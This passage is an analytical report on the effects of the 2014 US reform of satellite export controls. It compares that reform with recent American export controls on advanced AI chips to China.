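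Buyers can also evade the controls by routing parts through an allied country, as a case involving Russia shows. The Bureau of Industry and Security penalized Vorago, an American chip company, which admitted conspiring with Russian and Bulgarian businesspeople from 2014 to 2019. Vorago shipped radiation-hardened memory wafers, classified under 9A515.e.1, to a company in Bulgaria, a NATO member, and that company sent them on to Russia. A buyer in China could use the same method. As exporting to allies becomes easier, the ban depends more on exporters and investigators noticing where the parts go next.

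### Evidence of the ban's effect on China

Exports to China were effectively barred both before and after the 2014 reform, so comparing the two periods cannot show what the ban does. The remaining evidence is individual transactions and China's own progress in space.

The clearest example is China's attempt to buy imaging satellites from Europe, which the United States blocked, according to the 1248 report. The case shows that control over a few parts can deny China an entire foreign system, at least when the seller can't easily replace them. But it predates the Commerce rules, the account comes from the government that blocked the sale, and it doesn't show whether China got the same images another way.

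American export controls did not stop China from becoming a major space power. China built and launched communications satellites for Nigeria in 2007 and Venezuela in 2008, completed its BeiDou satellite-navigation network in 2020, and finished assembling a space station in 2022. These achievements do not show whether the controls slowed China down. A shortage of American parts could have delayed Chinese projects, but it could also have pushed Chinese companies to develop replacements sooner.

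The ban puts more direct pressure on China's business of launching satellites for others. A foreign operator that wants to use a Chinese rocket needs a satellite without controlled American parts. This rules out much of the market, although some European manufacturers have offered satellites designed without them. The operator may also lose the Department of Defense as a customer, because the department's 2018 rule restricts its purchases of some foreign satellite services, partly based on where the satellites and rockets come from. The rule applies to Russia and the countries named in the 2013 act.

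China's rocket makers lose revenue when an operator gives up a Chinese launch for these reasons. But if the operator switches to a satellite without American parts, the Chinese launch goes ahead and American suppliers lose revenue instead.

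## What happened to licensing, sales and security after 2014

When the Commerce and State departments published their satellite rules in May 2014, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected about 1,500 more license applications a year and 1,935 uses a year of License Exception STA, the exception for close allies. The State Department wrote in the Federal Register that it did not expect the transfer to change exports by $100 million or more.

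BIS seems to have taken its STA figure from the 1248 report, which gave the same number of licenses in 2011 for satellite parts going to close partners. BIS apparently assumed that each of those licenses would become one STA transaction. State predicted only that the transfer's economic effects would stay below $100 million, a threshold used in federal law to identify rules with large economic effects.

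### License applications

The number of license applications fell by 57 percent. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Applications and U.S. Exports*, State received an average of 365 applications a month for Category XV items before the transfer. Afterward, through December 2016, State received 68 a month and BIS received another 90 for items in the 9x515 entries, for a total of 158.

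License applications to the State Department fell more steeply for satellites than for any other category in the wider reform. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Statistics of Licensing under Export Control Reform* puts the drop at 81 percent, compared with 56.5 percent for all 15 categories that had changed by then.

The table gives cumulative figures from June 27, 2014, when the first satellite items moved. The later columns use the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Applications and Exports*, *Fourth Rule of USML to CCL Regulatory Change* and *BIS Licensing of 600-Series, 9x515, and Firearms Items*.

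| | To Dec. 2016 | To March 2018 | To June 2021 | To June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State applications per month, Category XV | 68 | 54 | – | – |
| BIS applications per month, 9x515 | 90 | 91 | 80 | 76 |
| Share of BIS applications approved | 79.5% | 81.5% | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Exports of 9x515 items | $4.0 billion | $6.5 billion | $10.5 billion | – |
| Share of export value under BIS licenses | 82.5% | 63.5% | 63.2% | – |
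| Share of export value under STA | 10.9% | 28.5% | 24.8% | – |

BIS's forecast of 1,500 applications a year was too high. Applications initially averaged 90 a month, or 1,080 a year. That average includes four and a half months in 2014 when only radiation-hardened circuits had moved to the Commerce Control List, but even if every application had come after November 10, the rate would have been about 1,270 a year. The rate later fell to about 710 a year between June 2021 and June 2023.

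Applications fell from 365 to 158 partly because Commerce lets companies put several orders into one application, which State did not. This saves companies work, but the 158 applications may cover as many sales as the 365 did.

The STA forecast is harder to check, because BIS's statistics give the value of STA exports but not the number of transactions. To reach 1,935 transactions a year by the end of 2016, STA would have had to account for about three-quarters of the 6,549 shipments of satellite items. That is possible even though STA's share of the value was only 11 percent, because most shipments are parts, while finished satellites make up most of the value. French Guiana, where Europe launches its rockets, received 49 shipments worth about $27 million each, while Germany received 1,291 worth about $55,000 each.

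BIS's figures also don't show whether exports changed by less than $100 million, as State forecast, because the series starts in June 2014 and has no earlier year to compare. Exports totaled $10.5 billion in seven years, or about $1.5 billion a year, but companies had exported the same kinds of items under State licenses before 2014, so the total doesn't measure the change.

BIS valued the license applications it had processed by June 2021 at $129.7 billion, but those it had processed by June 2023 at only about $37.5 billion, even though both totals are cumulative. The difference is probably because the 2023 report counts only the part of each application that falls under the relevant entry. Both figures far exceed actual exports, since a company can apply for more than it ends up selling.

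The Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Fourth Rule of USML to CCL Regulatory Change*, which runs to December 2020, has a plainer error in its shipment counts. It lists 5,944 shipments to Saudi Arabia and eight to India, while the edition six months later lists four to Saudi Arabia and 902 to India. The counts in the earlier table add up to 120 percent of the total, so someone probably put them in the wrong rows. The dollar values match those in the later edition.

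### Approvals, denials and waiting times

By June 2023 BIS had approved 7,019 of the 8,175 applications for satellite items and denied 97, or 1.2 percent. It had revoked 39 licenses and returned 1,020 applications without action, which it does when, for example, an application is incomplete or the export needs no license. For the 600 series, the military items that moved to Commerce in the same reform, it approved 90.3 percent and denied 0.3 percent.

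A low denial rate is weak evidence of how strict the controls are. Companies have little reason to apply for licenses to export to China, because the policy is to deny them. Many of the easiest cases go through STA and are not counted, so the denial rate for satellites could rise without BIS becoming any stricter.

BIS approved more licenses for India (1,182) than for any other country. In 2014 exporters could not send satellite items to India under license exception STA. They could use STA for Japan and France, yet those countries ranked second and third, with more than 1,600 approvals between them. Some of those licenses must have covered items that STA excludes, such as source code. Exporters may have sought others because they preferred a signed license to an exception whose conditions they had to judge for themselves.

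The published average processing times cover BIS licenses of every kind. The Export Law Blog reported that the average fell from 31 days in 2010 to 23 in 2014, even though applications grew from about 22,000 to 31,000. The US-China Business Council (2026), a trade group for American companies that do business in China, cites BIS annual reports showing that the average rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025. BIS processed nearly 20 percent fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023. It nonetheless wrote in its annual report that it had processed licenses "expeditiously".

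The 62-day average includes disputed exports of other technologies, so an application for a satellite part bound for a friendly country may take much less time. Still, Commerce processed applications faster in 2014, when companies moved there from State, than it does now. These delays make STA more valuable.

### What companies reported before the transfer

Two government surveys supplied most of the evidence that the ITAR were hurting American companies. In the first, published in 2007, the Air Force Research Laboratory and BIS surveyed 274 space companies, and 202 responded. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner 2020), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), summarizes the results. Companies blamed ITAR licensing for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or about $588 million a year. That equaled 17 percent of the industry's foreign sales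 but only about 1 percent of its total revenue, because the US government bought so much of what the industry made.

The second survey was much larger. The Air Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to map the whole space supply chain. BIS ran the survey from June 2012 to April 2013. The law required companies to respond, which reduced the risk of hearing mainly from those with a grievance. BIS published the results for export controls in *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014).

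Of the 3,780 organizations that responded, 995 had used the export control system for space products between 2009 and 2012. About 35 percent of those 995 said the controls had cost them sales. Each chose a dollar range for its losses, and BIS added up the ranges to get a total between $988 million and $2 billion over the four years. Two organizations each reported losses above $100 million, together making up at least a fifth of the lower estimate, while 226 reported losses below $2 million.

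Both figures are American sellers' estimates of what foreign buyers would have done under different rules. If three American companies lost the same contract to a French one, all three could have reported it. Many respondents also stood to gain from looser rules, and BIS, which published the survey three months before the 2014 rule, stood to gain authority over satellites. The losses may be real, but these problems make the totals unreliable.

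The Deep Dive also suggests that a transfer to Commerce would not recover all the lost exports. In it, 336 organizations said they had avoided exporting products under the ITAR, and 201 said the same of the EAR. Of those 201, 27 confused the two and cited the ITAR as their reason for avoiding the EAR. One large company turned down an order for magnets from a Canadian satellite supplier because it could not tell whether the rules covered them.

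State's forecast that the transfer would change exports by less than $100 million raises a similar doubt. If the forecast was right, the transfer could recover at most 20 to 40 percent of the survey's totals of $247 million to $500 million a year. State did not explain the difference and may not have used the survey.

### The fall in American market share

According to the 2007 study, the American share of global satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005. Advocates of reform repeated these numbers for years as proof of what the 1999 law had done. BIS repeated them in its 2014 Deep Dive without adding figures for later years.

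Using revenue figures from the Satellite Industry Association (SIA), the trade group for American satellite companies, Hoffner found that the share was already returning to its earlier level by 2009. In 2013, when every American satellite was still controlled as a munition, it reached 69 percent, higher than in any previous year of the series. Hoffner concedes that the share might have been higher still without the ITAR, but the rule alone cannot explain a fall that reversed while the rule was in place.

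The figure follows the industry's practice of recording a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the customer ordered it. Satellites launched between 1996 and 1998 therefore mostly came from orders in the early 1990s. Hoffner concludes that the supposed baseline of light regulation consists largely of sales under the ITAR. This is slightly overstated, since State had transferred some communications satellites to Commerce in October 1992, but the baseline at least mixes sales under the two systems.

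Many of the orders behind the 2002–2005 figures did come after the 1999 law, but they also came around the time the dot-com boom collapsed. Iridium and Globalstar, two American satellite operators, went bankrupt, and Teledesic canceled a large planned constellation. If American operators tend to buy from American manufacturers, their troubles would have lowered the American share even if the ITAR had driven away no foreign customers.

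The figure also leaves out lost sales of American parts, which companies complained about a great deal, because it assigns each satellite's revenue to the manufacturer of the complete satellite. When a French manufacturer replaces an American valve with a German one, the French share stays the same. Market share is thus a poor test of whether the see-through rule drove buyers away from American parts. The claim that it did was one of the main arguments for the reform.

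A figure from soon after the transfer would also be of little use, because customers had ordered most of the satellites launched in 2015 or 2016 before the rules changed.

### "ITAR-free" satellites

The French company Alcatel Space began marketing satellites without ITAR-controlled parts in 2002, and its successor, Thales Alenia Space, continued to do so. These satellites could launch on Chinese rockets, while American law kept any satellite with American munitions-list parts off them. For the reform's supporters, this was a vivid example of a rule that helped foreign competitors. By Hoffner's count, 223 organizations in the Deep Dive said that export controls had encouraged foreign companies to offer such products.

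Hoffner doubts that these satellites had much effect on the market. The first one launched on April 12, 2005, so they could have influenced only the last year of the 2002–2005 figures. By 2013, the year before the transfer, Thales had discontinued the line. A State Department investigation had found that its best-selling model, the Spacebus 4000, had never been free of controlled parts. American suppliers, including Aeroflex of New York, had sold components for it without the required licenses.

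The transfer did not bring about the end of the ITAR-free satellite, because the main product was already gone. It also did not remove the original motive for these satellites, which was chiefly access to China, because the ban continued.

Hoffner's evidence is stronger for complete satellites than for parts. In the Deep Dive, one American supplier said that European customers had asked local companies to design equivalents of its products, and that those companies then also sold them in the United States in direct competition with it. Another respondent, a very small company, was licensing its thruster technology to European and Japanese companies because it found selling abroad difficult. The end of one French satellite line did not undo such changes. A European company that had paid to develop a part would go on selling it after 2014, and simpler American paperwork gave its customers only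 a modest reason to switch back.

### What companies said after the transfer

SIA's *Export Control Reform* welcomed the new rules, which SIA had sought for more than 15 years. It credited them with moving tens of thousands of parts off the munitions list and ending "unnecessary constraints" on American competitiveness. It also complained that the government still restricted much satellite technology, including electric propulsion, star trackers, rocket engines and telescopes with apertures below one meter. Some of these items were on the munitions list and others were under Commerce control. Star trackers, for instance, mostly fall under Commerce entries, so moving an item off the munitions list had not by itself satisfied the industry.

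More than three years after the transfer, the journalist Peter de Selding answered "Yes, but…" in *Has U.S. satellite export reform worked?* He wrote that people at space conferences were still nervous at the mention of the ITAR, that the reform had not changed anything for China or for launch vehicles, and that some satellite and ground equipment still counted as military. That nervousness can affect sales, because a foreign buyer who does not know that the rules have changed, or does not trust the change to last, may go on avoiding American parts that are now easy to get.

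Companies also had to work under two systems. Before 2014 a satellite manufacturer could treat nearly everything it made as a munition. Afterward it had to sort its products between two lists, train staff in both sets of rules and, if even one product remained under State's control, keep paying State's registration fee. State still received 54 applications a month in early 2018, which gives a rough idea of how much business remained there. State had predicted that up to 5,000 companies could drop their registration once it had revised the whole munitions list, but it gave no separate figure for satellites, so it is unclear how many space companies stopped paying the fee.

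When BIS asked for comments on its space controls in 2019, it heard from 12 companies, four trade associations, two universities and one individual. Many wanted more items moved off the munitions list, but some objected to Commerce's own rules:

- One wanted lighter controls on small CubeSats, satellites built from standard 10-centimeter cubes, because companies now sold them off the shelf.
- Another wanted a named entry for certain ground equipment, which Commerce controlled only through the catch-all paragraph for parts.
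- A third wanted the government to review a fifth of both lists every year.

BIS declined all three requests in its October 2024 proposal. One commenter instead urged BIS to keep strict controls on items with obvious military uses, such as heat shields for re-entry.

The closest thing to a follow-up to the Deep Dive is a survey that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began in March 2023 with NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs weather satellites. The survey was mandatory and included questions about the effects of export controls (BIS, *Commerce, NASA Begin U.S. Civil Space Industrial Base Assessment*, 2023). It covered more than 1,700 companies and suppliers (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). BIS used their views on export controls to write its 2024 proposal, but the proposal contains none of the survey's figures.

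Even with those figures, the two surveys would be hard to compare. The Deep Dive covered military, intelligence, civil and commercial work, while the newer survey focused on suppliers to NASA and NOAA. A fall in reported losses could reflect the reform or the different mix of companies. BIS could reduce the problem by comparing the answers of companies that took part in both.

### Why sales figures cannot isolate the reform

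Subtracting each of BIS's cumulative totals from the next gives a rough picture of exports over time.

| Period | Exports of 9x515 items per year | STA share of value |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 to Dec. 2016 | $1.6 billion | 11% |
| Jan. 2017 to March 2018 | $2.0 billion | 56% |
| April 2018 to June 2021 | $1.2 billion | 19% |

A few large satellites can account for most of a year's exports, so the table can't reliably show whether the reform increased exports or whether companies were learning to use STA. The first two rows suggest that both happened, while the third suggests the reverse. During the 15 months of the second period, exports to France grew by almost $1 billion, more than a third of the total. A few expensive shipments to one STA country could have produced both the high sales and the high STA share.

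Changes in the market would also have reduced exports under any set of rules. Orders for large communications satellites, which had dominated the export trade, fell sharply in the second half of the 2010s, as operators hesitated to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on satellites that new constellations might soon undercut.

Cheaper launches affected the figures in another way. French Guiana received about a quarter of the value of all 9x515 exports through June 2021. As reusable rockets lowered launch prices in the United States, more foreign customers had reason to launch from Florida. A satellite launched there is not shipped to French Guiana, so recorded exports to that destination fall even if the manufacturer sells just as many satellites.

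The American satellite industry can also grow while its exports shrink, because some companies build satellites for their own constellations. SpaceX builds its Starlink satellites, launches them on its own rockets from American soil and operates them itself, so it can put thousands into orbit without exporting any. Hoffner counted 16 companies in 2020 with plans for up to 20,000 satellites in the following decade, compared with about 2,200 then in operation.

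Other changes may have raised exports. Hoffner points out that military space spending was falling when the government loosened the rules, both in the 1990s and in 2014, while commercial activity was at a record. Suppliers who lost government orders would have looked harder for foreign customers even without the reform.

A better test would compare how sales to Germany and Japan changed for parts that moved to Commerce in 2014 and for similar parts that stayed on the munitions list. A general slump in satellite orders should affect both groups. If, for example, sales of the transferred parts rose 30 percent and sales of the others rose 20 percent, the extra 10 percentage points would be a first estimate of the reform's effect. Economists call this method difference in differences.

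The two groups are not perfectly comparable. Officials moved the parts that foreign companies already sold and kept those that mostly came from the United States, so the transferred parts already faced more competition. The researcher could partly correct for this by repeating the comparison in countries where STA was not available. If the transferred parts gained only where exporters could use STA, easier licensing would be the likely cause.

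Researchers could also study the October 2024 rule on unnamed satellite parts, which ended the license requirement for some countries on a single date and kept it for others. They could compare exports of the same part to both groups before and after the change. Data from foreign manufacturers would help even more, because the see-through rule influenced their choice of suppliers. Comparing the share of American components in European satellites ordered before and after 2014 would directly test the claim that the ITAR drove buyers away.

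### Evidence on security

The reform's supporters argued that it would improve security by giving officials more time for doubtful exports and by making American suppliers healthier. By the end of 2016, the two departments together were receiving about 2,500 fewer satellite applications a year, but no published figure shows how reviewers used the time this freed. The Deep Dive found that 94 percent of the organizations using the export control system also supplied at least one part of the US government, so foreign sales help support companies on which the military depends. But there is no comparable later survey to show whether those companies grew stronger.

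BIS must report to Congress each year on how export controls affect national security. Its fiscal 2025 report described the effect as positive because the controls had kept sensitive items from reaching "parties of concern". This is the agency's judgment of its own work, and it covers all dual-use goods, not only satellites.

By March 2018 American companies had sent $166 million of 9x515 items to Hong Kong, most of it after the end of 2016. American export rules treated Hong Kong as a separate destination from mainland China until 2020, so the ban on China did not apply to these exports. They show how much a destination-based control depends on which territories officials count as part of a restricted country. The items cannot be identified from the trade figures, and a Hong Kong company may have bought an ordinary communications satellite.

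Russia, the other case, was not in Country Group D:5 when the transfer took effect, and American companies had sent it $237 million of 9x515 items by June 2021. Some of these were probably satellites sent for launch on Russian rockets, which would not have stayed in the country. Two years later, BIS had revoked 39 licenses, 34 of them for satellite exports to Russia. Because the controls vary by destination, BIS can tighten them quickly when relations worsen. Revoking a license can stop later shipments, but it cannot recover parts or drawings that have already arrived.

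No major loss of satellite technology has come to light since the transfer, but one may have occurred undetected. Investigators find only some diversions, and companies settle some cases years after the event. The Vorago conspiracy to supply Russia, for example, lasted about five years.

An empty public record would be only weak evidence that no serious losses occurred. If each diversion independently has a probability p of becoming public, the chance that all k diversions stay hidden is (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 10 percent chance of discovery each, ten diversions would all stay hidden about 35 percent of the time. The record is also not empty, since the Vorago case involved items that had moved to Commerce.

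That case does not prove that the transfer made diversion more common, either. Aeroflex's unlicensed parts went into French satellites while the ITAR were fully in force, and some of those satellites were designed to fly on Chinese rockets. There are too few public cases to compare the rate of violations under the two systems, which a fair judgment would require.

Random inspections would provide better evidence, because checks limited to buyers whom officials suspect do not represent ordinary trade. If officials picked 300 STA shipments at random and found every item in place, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of STA shipments had items missing. Checking 300 licensed shipments the same way would show whether reviewing exports in advance makes a measurable difference.

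## Using the satellite design for AI chips

The government created graduated controls for satellites in 2014 by loosening a control that had covered every satellite, whereas it created them for AI chips by restricting nearly open trade. Until the fall of 2022, an American company could sell its best AI processor to most civilian buyers in China without a license, and most of the rules since then have closed part of that market.

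Satellites were already controlled, so the departments that reviewed them had years of license records to inform the new rules. BIS had no comparable records for AI chips because companies had not needed to apply for licenses. The starting point also changes the effect of a mistake. A company whose harmless satellite part stays under control complains and keeps applying for licenses, while buyers can stockpile a powerful chip that was left uncontrolled until someone notices.

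### Performance thresholds

The first chip rule, which BIS issued on October 7, 2022, required a license to send a chip to China if it met both of these conditions:

- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, was at least 4,800;
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

BIS included the second condition because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But the control covered only chips that met both conditions. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the full processing speed of its controlled A100 but a link of 400 gigabytes per second. It made the same change to its next model, the H100, and called the version with the slower link the H800.

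A year later BIS dropped the link test. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the October 2023 rules as closing loopholes in the earlier ones. The new rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula doubles it because each step counts as two operations. An H100 can perform about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800.

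The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only the parts made with advanced transistors. Without this second measure, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from many small chips that each fell below the TPP limit. A data center chip is in the stricter class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A less strict class covers other chips with a density of at least 1.6 if their TPP is 2,400 or more, or at least 3.2 if their TPP is between 1,600 and 2,400.

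| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

Nvidia designed the H20 after the 2023 rules. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density of about 2.9 is below the 3.2 threshold for chips with its TPP. The formula does not count memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it well suited to running trained models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The government reversed course that July.

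The aperture limit for satellites has a similar gap, since it ignores altitude. The gap matters more for chips because a manufacturer needs only a few months to switch off part of a processor or slow its links, and can then sell hundreds of thousands of the modified chips. A satellite builder can get under the aperture limit only by using a smaller telescope, which gives the customer a worse picture.

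### Country tiers and quantity caps

The AI Diffusion Rule was the chip rule that most resembled the satellite design, but it never went into operation. BIS published it on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Like the 2014 satellite rule, it required licenses for almost the whole world, with an exception for close allies and a presumption that officials would refuse sales to embargoed countries. It also capped quantities, which the satellite rules have never done.

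| Group | Examples | What the Diffusion Rule would have allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | No national cap for buyers based in the group |
| Most other countries | Brazil, India, Poland, Singapore | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 through 2027 |
| Country Group D:5 and Macau | China, Russia | Presumption of denial |

A cap of 790 million TPP is about 50,000 H100s. Buyers in the middle group could exceed it in two ways. A company could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without using any of its country's allowance. A data center operator that met security standards could apply to become a "validated end user" with a much larger allowance, which would have reached about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the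 rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying it to those willing to accept security conditions. The rule also controlled the weights of some AI models.

Quantity caps make more sense for chips than for satellites. A country that has bought one communications satellite can already communicate, and a second adds less. Computing power adds up, so ten thousand chips can train a model that one thousand could not train in a reasonable time. If officials review each sale separately, they can approve a series of orders that are each harmless but together make a total they would have refused.

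But the Diffusion Rule drew its allied tier much more narrowly than the satellite rules do. Exporters could send a communications satellite to Poland or Portugal, both NATO members, under License Exception STA, but the Diffusion Rule capped chip exports to both countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law-firm analysis, reports that industry, partners and allies protested. In May 2025, days before companies had to begin complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

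The formal rescission came 18 months later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule returns to the older approach of requiring a license only for named destinations. It restores the earlier requirements for country groups that BIS considers a national security or missile concern, or that are under an arms embargo, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

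Companies based in the United States, or owned by a parent based there, do not need a license to receive chips in the five countries. An American cloud company can equip a data center in Malaysia without applying for a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for the same chips. The satellite rules make no such distinction. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported on December 1 that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere.

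### China as the excluded destination

Congress passed a law that bans sending satellites to China, and BIS cannot relax it. BIS sets the policy on chips for China in its own regulations, so an administration can change that policy without new legislation, as the current administration has.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but more memory, and its TPP is more than three times the limit of 4,800.

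The conditions are unusual for an export rule. According to the Federal Register notice, the chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply and that production for China will not take factory capacity from them. The buyer must have adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance. The law firm Pillsbury adds that a company's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half its shipments to American customers, and that the buyer must screen for unauthorized remote users.

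Several of these conditions protect the American chip supply more than they limit what China can do with the chips. The 50 percent cap, for instance, rises with American sales. If American customers buy a million H200s, Chinese customers may buy up to 500,000, whether or not that quantity is safe.

On November 19, 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used powers under the 2018 export control law to publish the AI chip license records, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS approved 879,868, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent and its subsidiaries. BIS gave these approvals within six months, according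 to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent and three other approved buyers are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some buyers were added only after BIS had approved their licenses.

The Diffusion Rule would have given India, a friendly country, a basic allowance of about 50,000 H100s over three years. BIS then approved more than 17 times as many chips for China in half a year, although some may have been weaker models. BIS could not have approved a satellite export to China without a presidential waiver.

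Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. China's government also controls imports, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) dates the first deliveries to August. Most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the Chinese mainland. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had sold $2.4 billion of the licensed products to China in the quarter ending October 25 but was no longer shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 chips, or about 9 percent of the number approved.

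### Remote use and visibility into permitted sales

A company can use a chip without possessing it by renting time on one in another country, sending its data over the internet and receiving the trained model the same way. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, the year satellites moved to the Commerce list. BIS already required a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's own data center in Malaysia, but no license was needed if the company rented the same chips from a Malaysian owner.

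The November 2026 rule closes much of this gap by controlling the hardware according to how the data center will use it, without declaring remote access an export. An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will supply more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies that are based in D:5 countries or Macau, or whose parent companies are based there. BIS will review applications case by case.

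Twelve million TPP is the combined performance of about 760 H200s, so a data center that rents 700 of them to one Chinese company is below the limit. The rule adds together data centers that are networked to work as a unit, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing one large cluster among several buildings. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated operators. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because training needs fast links among all the chips, but it would work well enough for running copies of a finished model.

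The control also applies if a data center changes its use later. An operator that bought its chips to serve local banks needs a license if it later rents them to a Chinese laboratory, even if someone else imported them. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

The rule reverses two choices that regulators made for satellites, the first of which concerns foreign products. Morrison Foerster notes that the data center control has no de minimis level and calls it a "see-through" provision, because American chips stay controlled inside a foreign-made server. The 2014 reform had relaxed that principle for satellites. A foreign server maker has fewer alternatives to an Nvidia chip than a satellite builder had to an American valve, so the principle should do less commercial harm when applied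 to chips, at least while Nvidia keeps its lead.

The other is an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat. State refused to exempt satellites based on their civilian purpose, and the same objection applies here, because chips that rank videos can also train a language model with different software. The exemption therefore depends on the data center's operator knowing what its customer is running, which is harder to check than the width of a telescope.

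The rule also requires factories to presume that an advanced chip ordered by an unapproved designer falls in the stricter class, which makes it harder to treat the chip as uncontrolled. BIS has removed some of the ways to rebut this presumption for designers in countries that face a license requirement.

American officials get less information about permitted chip sales than about satellite sales. A satellite exporter reports every shipment electronically, and under STA the buyer also signs a statement. Many AI chips go from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in a third country without passing through American customs, so no such report exists for them. The November rule fills part of this gap. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the exemption for American companies in the five countries depends on monthly reports. According to Morrison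 Foerster, whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must file them. The many countries where the chips need no license have no equivalent reporting requirement.

BIS wrote the 2014 satellite rules after a joint study and a round of public comments. The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the chip rule. The chip rule took effect on the day it was published, but comments are open until January 19, 2027, so details such as the 12 million threshold may still change.

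### Whether satellite controls are a warning

James Lewis, a former State and Commerce Department official who writes on technology policy, cites satellites as a case in which export controls cost American companies sales and did not stop China. If he is right, chip controls could repeat the failure on a larger scale, because American companies would lose a bigger market.

The claim about lost sales is uncertain, because American satellite manufacturers had regained their market share before the reform, though their parts suppliers may not have. China did become a major space power despite the controls, but a control can still be worthwhile if it causes a long enough delay.

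Chips also differ from satellites in who else can supply them. China could buy communications satellites from Europe, but it has no comparable second source for the best AI chips, because Nvidia and a few other American companies design them and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of them.

"What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap" (November 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The license records also suggest that China is short of chips. Chinese buyers would have had little reason to seek 3.4 million American chips if domestic factories could meet their needs, even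 allowing for companies that asked for more than they expected to buy.

This is good evidence that China is short of advanced chips, but weaker evidence that export limits on finished chips caused the shortage. Huawei's output depends on chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands and Japan supply much of it and, like the United States, restrict its sale to China. A government could accept Epoch AI's figures and conclude that it should tightly restrict equipment sales while selling China more chips. The opposing view is that when China cannot make enough chips, each one it imports adds to its total rather than replacing a Chinese one.

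Lewis's concern about lost sales also has some support. James writes that Chinese-made chips had already taken much of the market by the time the H200 arrived. Chinese officials had encouraged this by limiting imports, so it is hard to blame American controls alone. This also suggests that Nvidia would not recover its old position even if Washington lifted every restriction.

In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno compare export controls on China with those on the Soviet bloc, which the United States and its allies coordinated during the Cold War through a committee known as CoCom. They argue that coordination was difficult even against a common enemy with which the allies traded little. It is harder now, they argue, because China is a major trading partner of nearly all the allies and the technologies are developed by civilian companies.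 They focus less on whether a control hurts exporters than on whether the other suppliers will keep to it.

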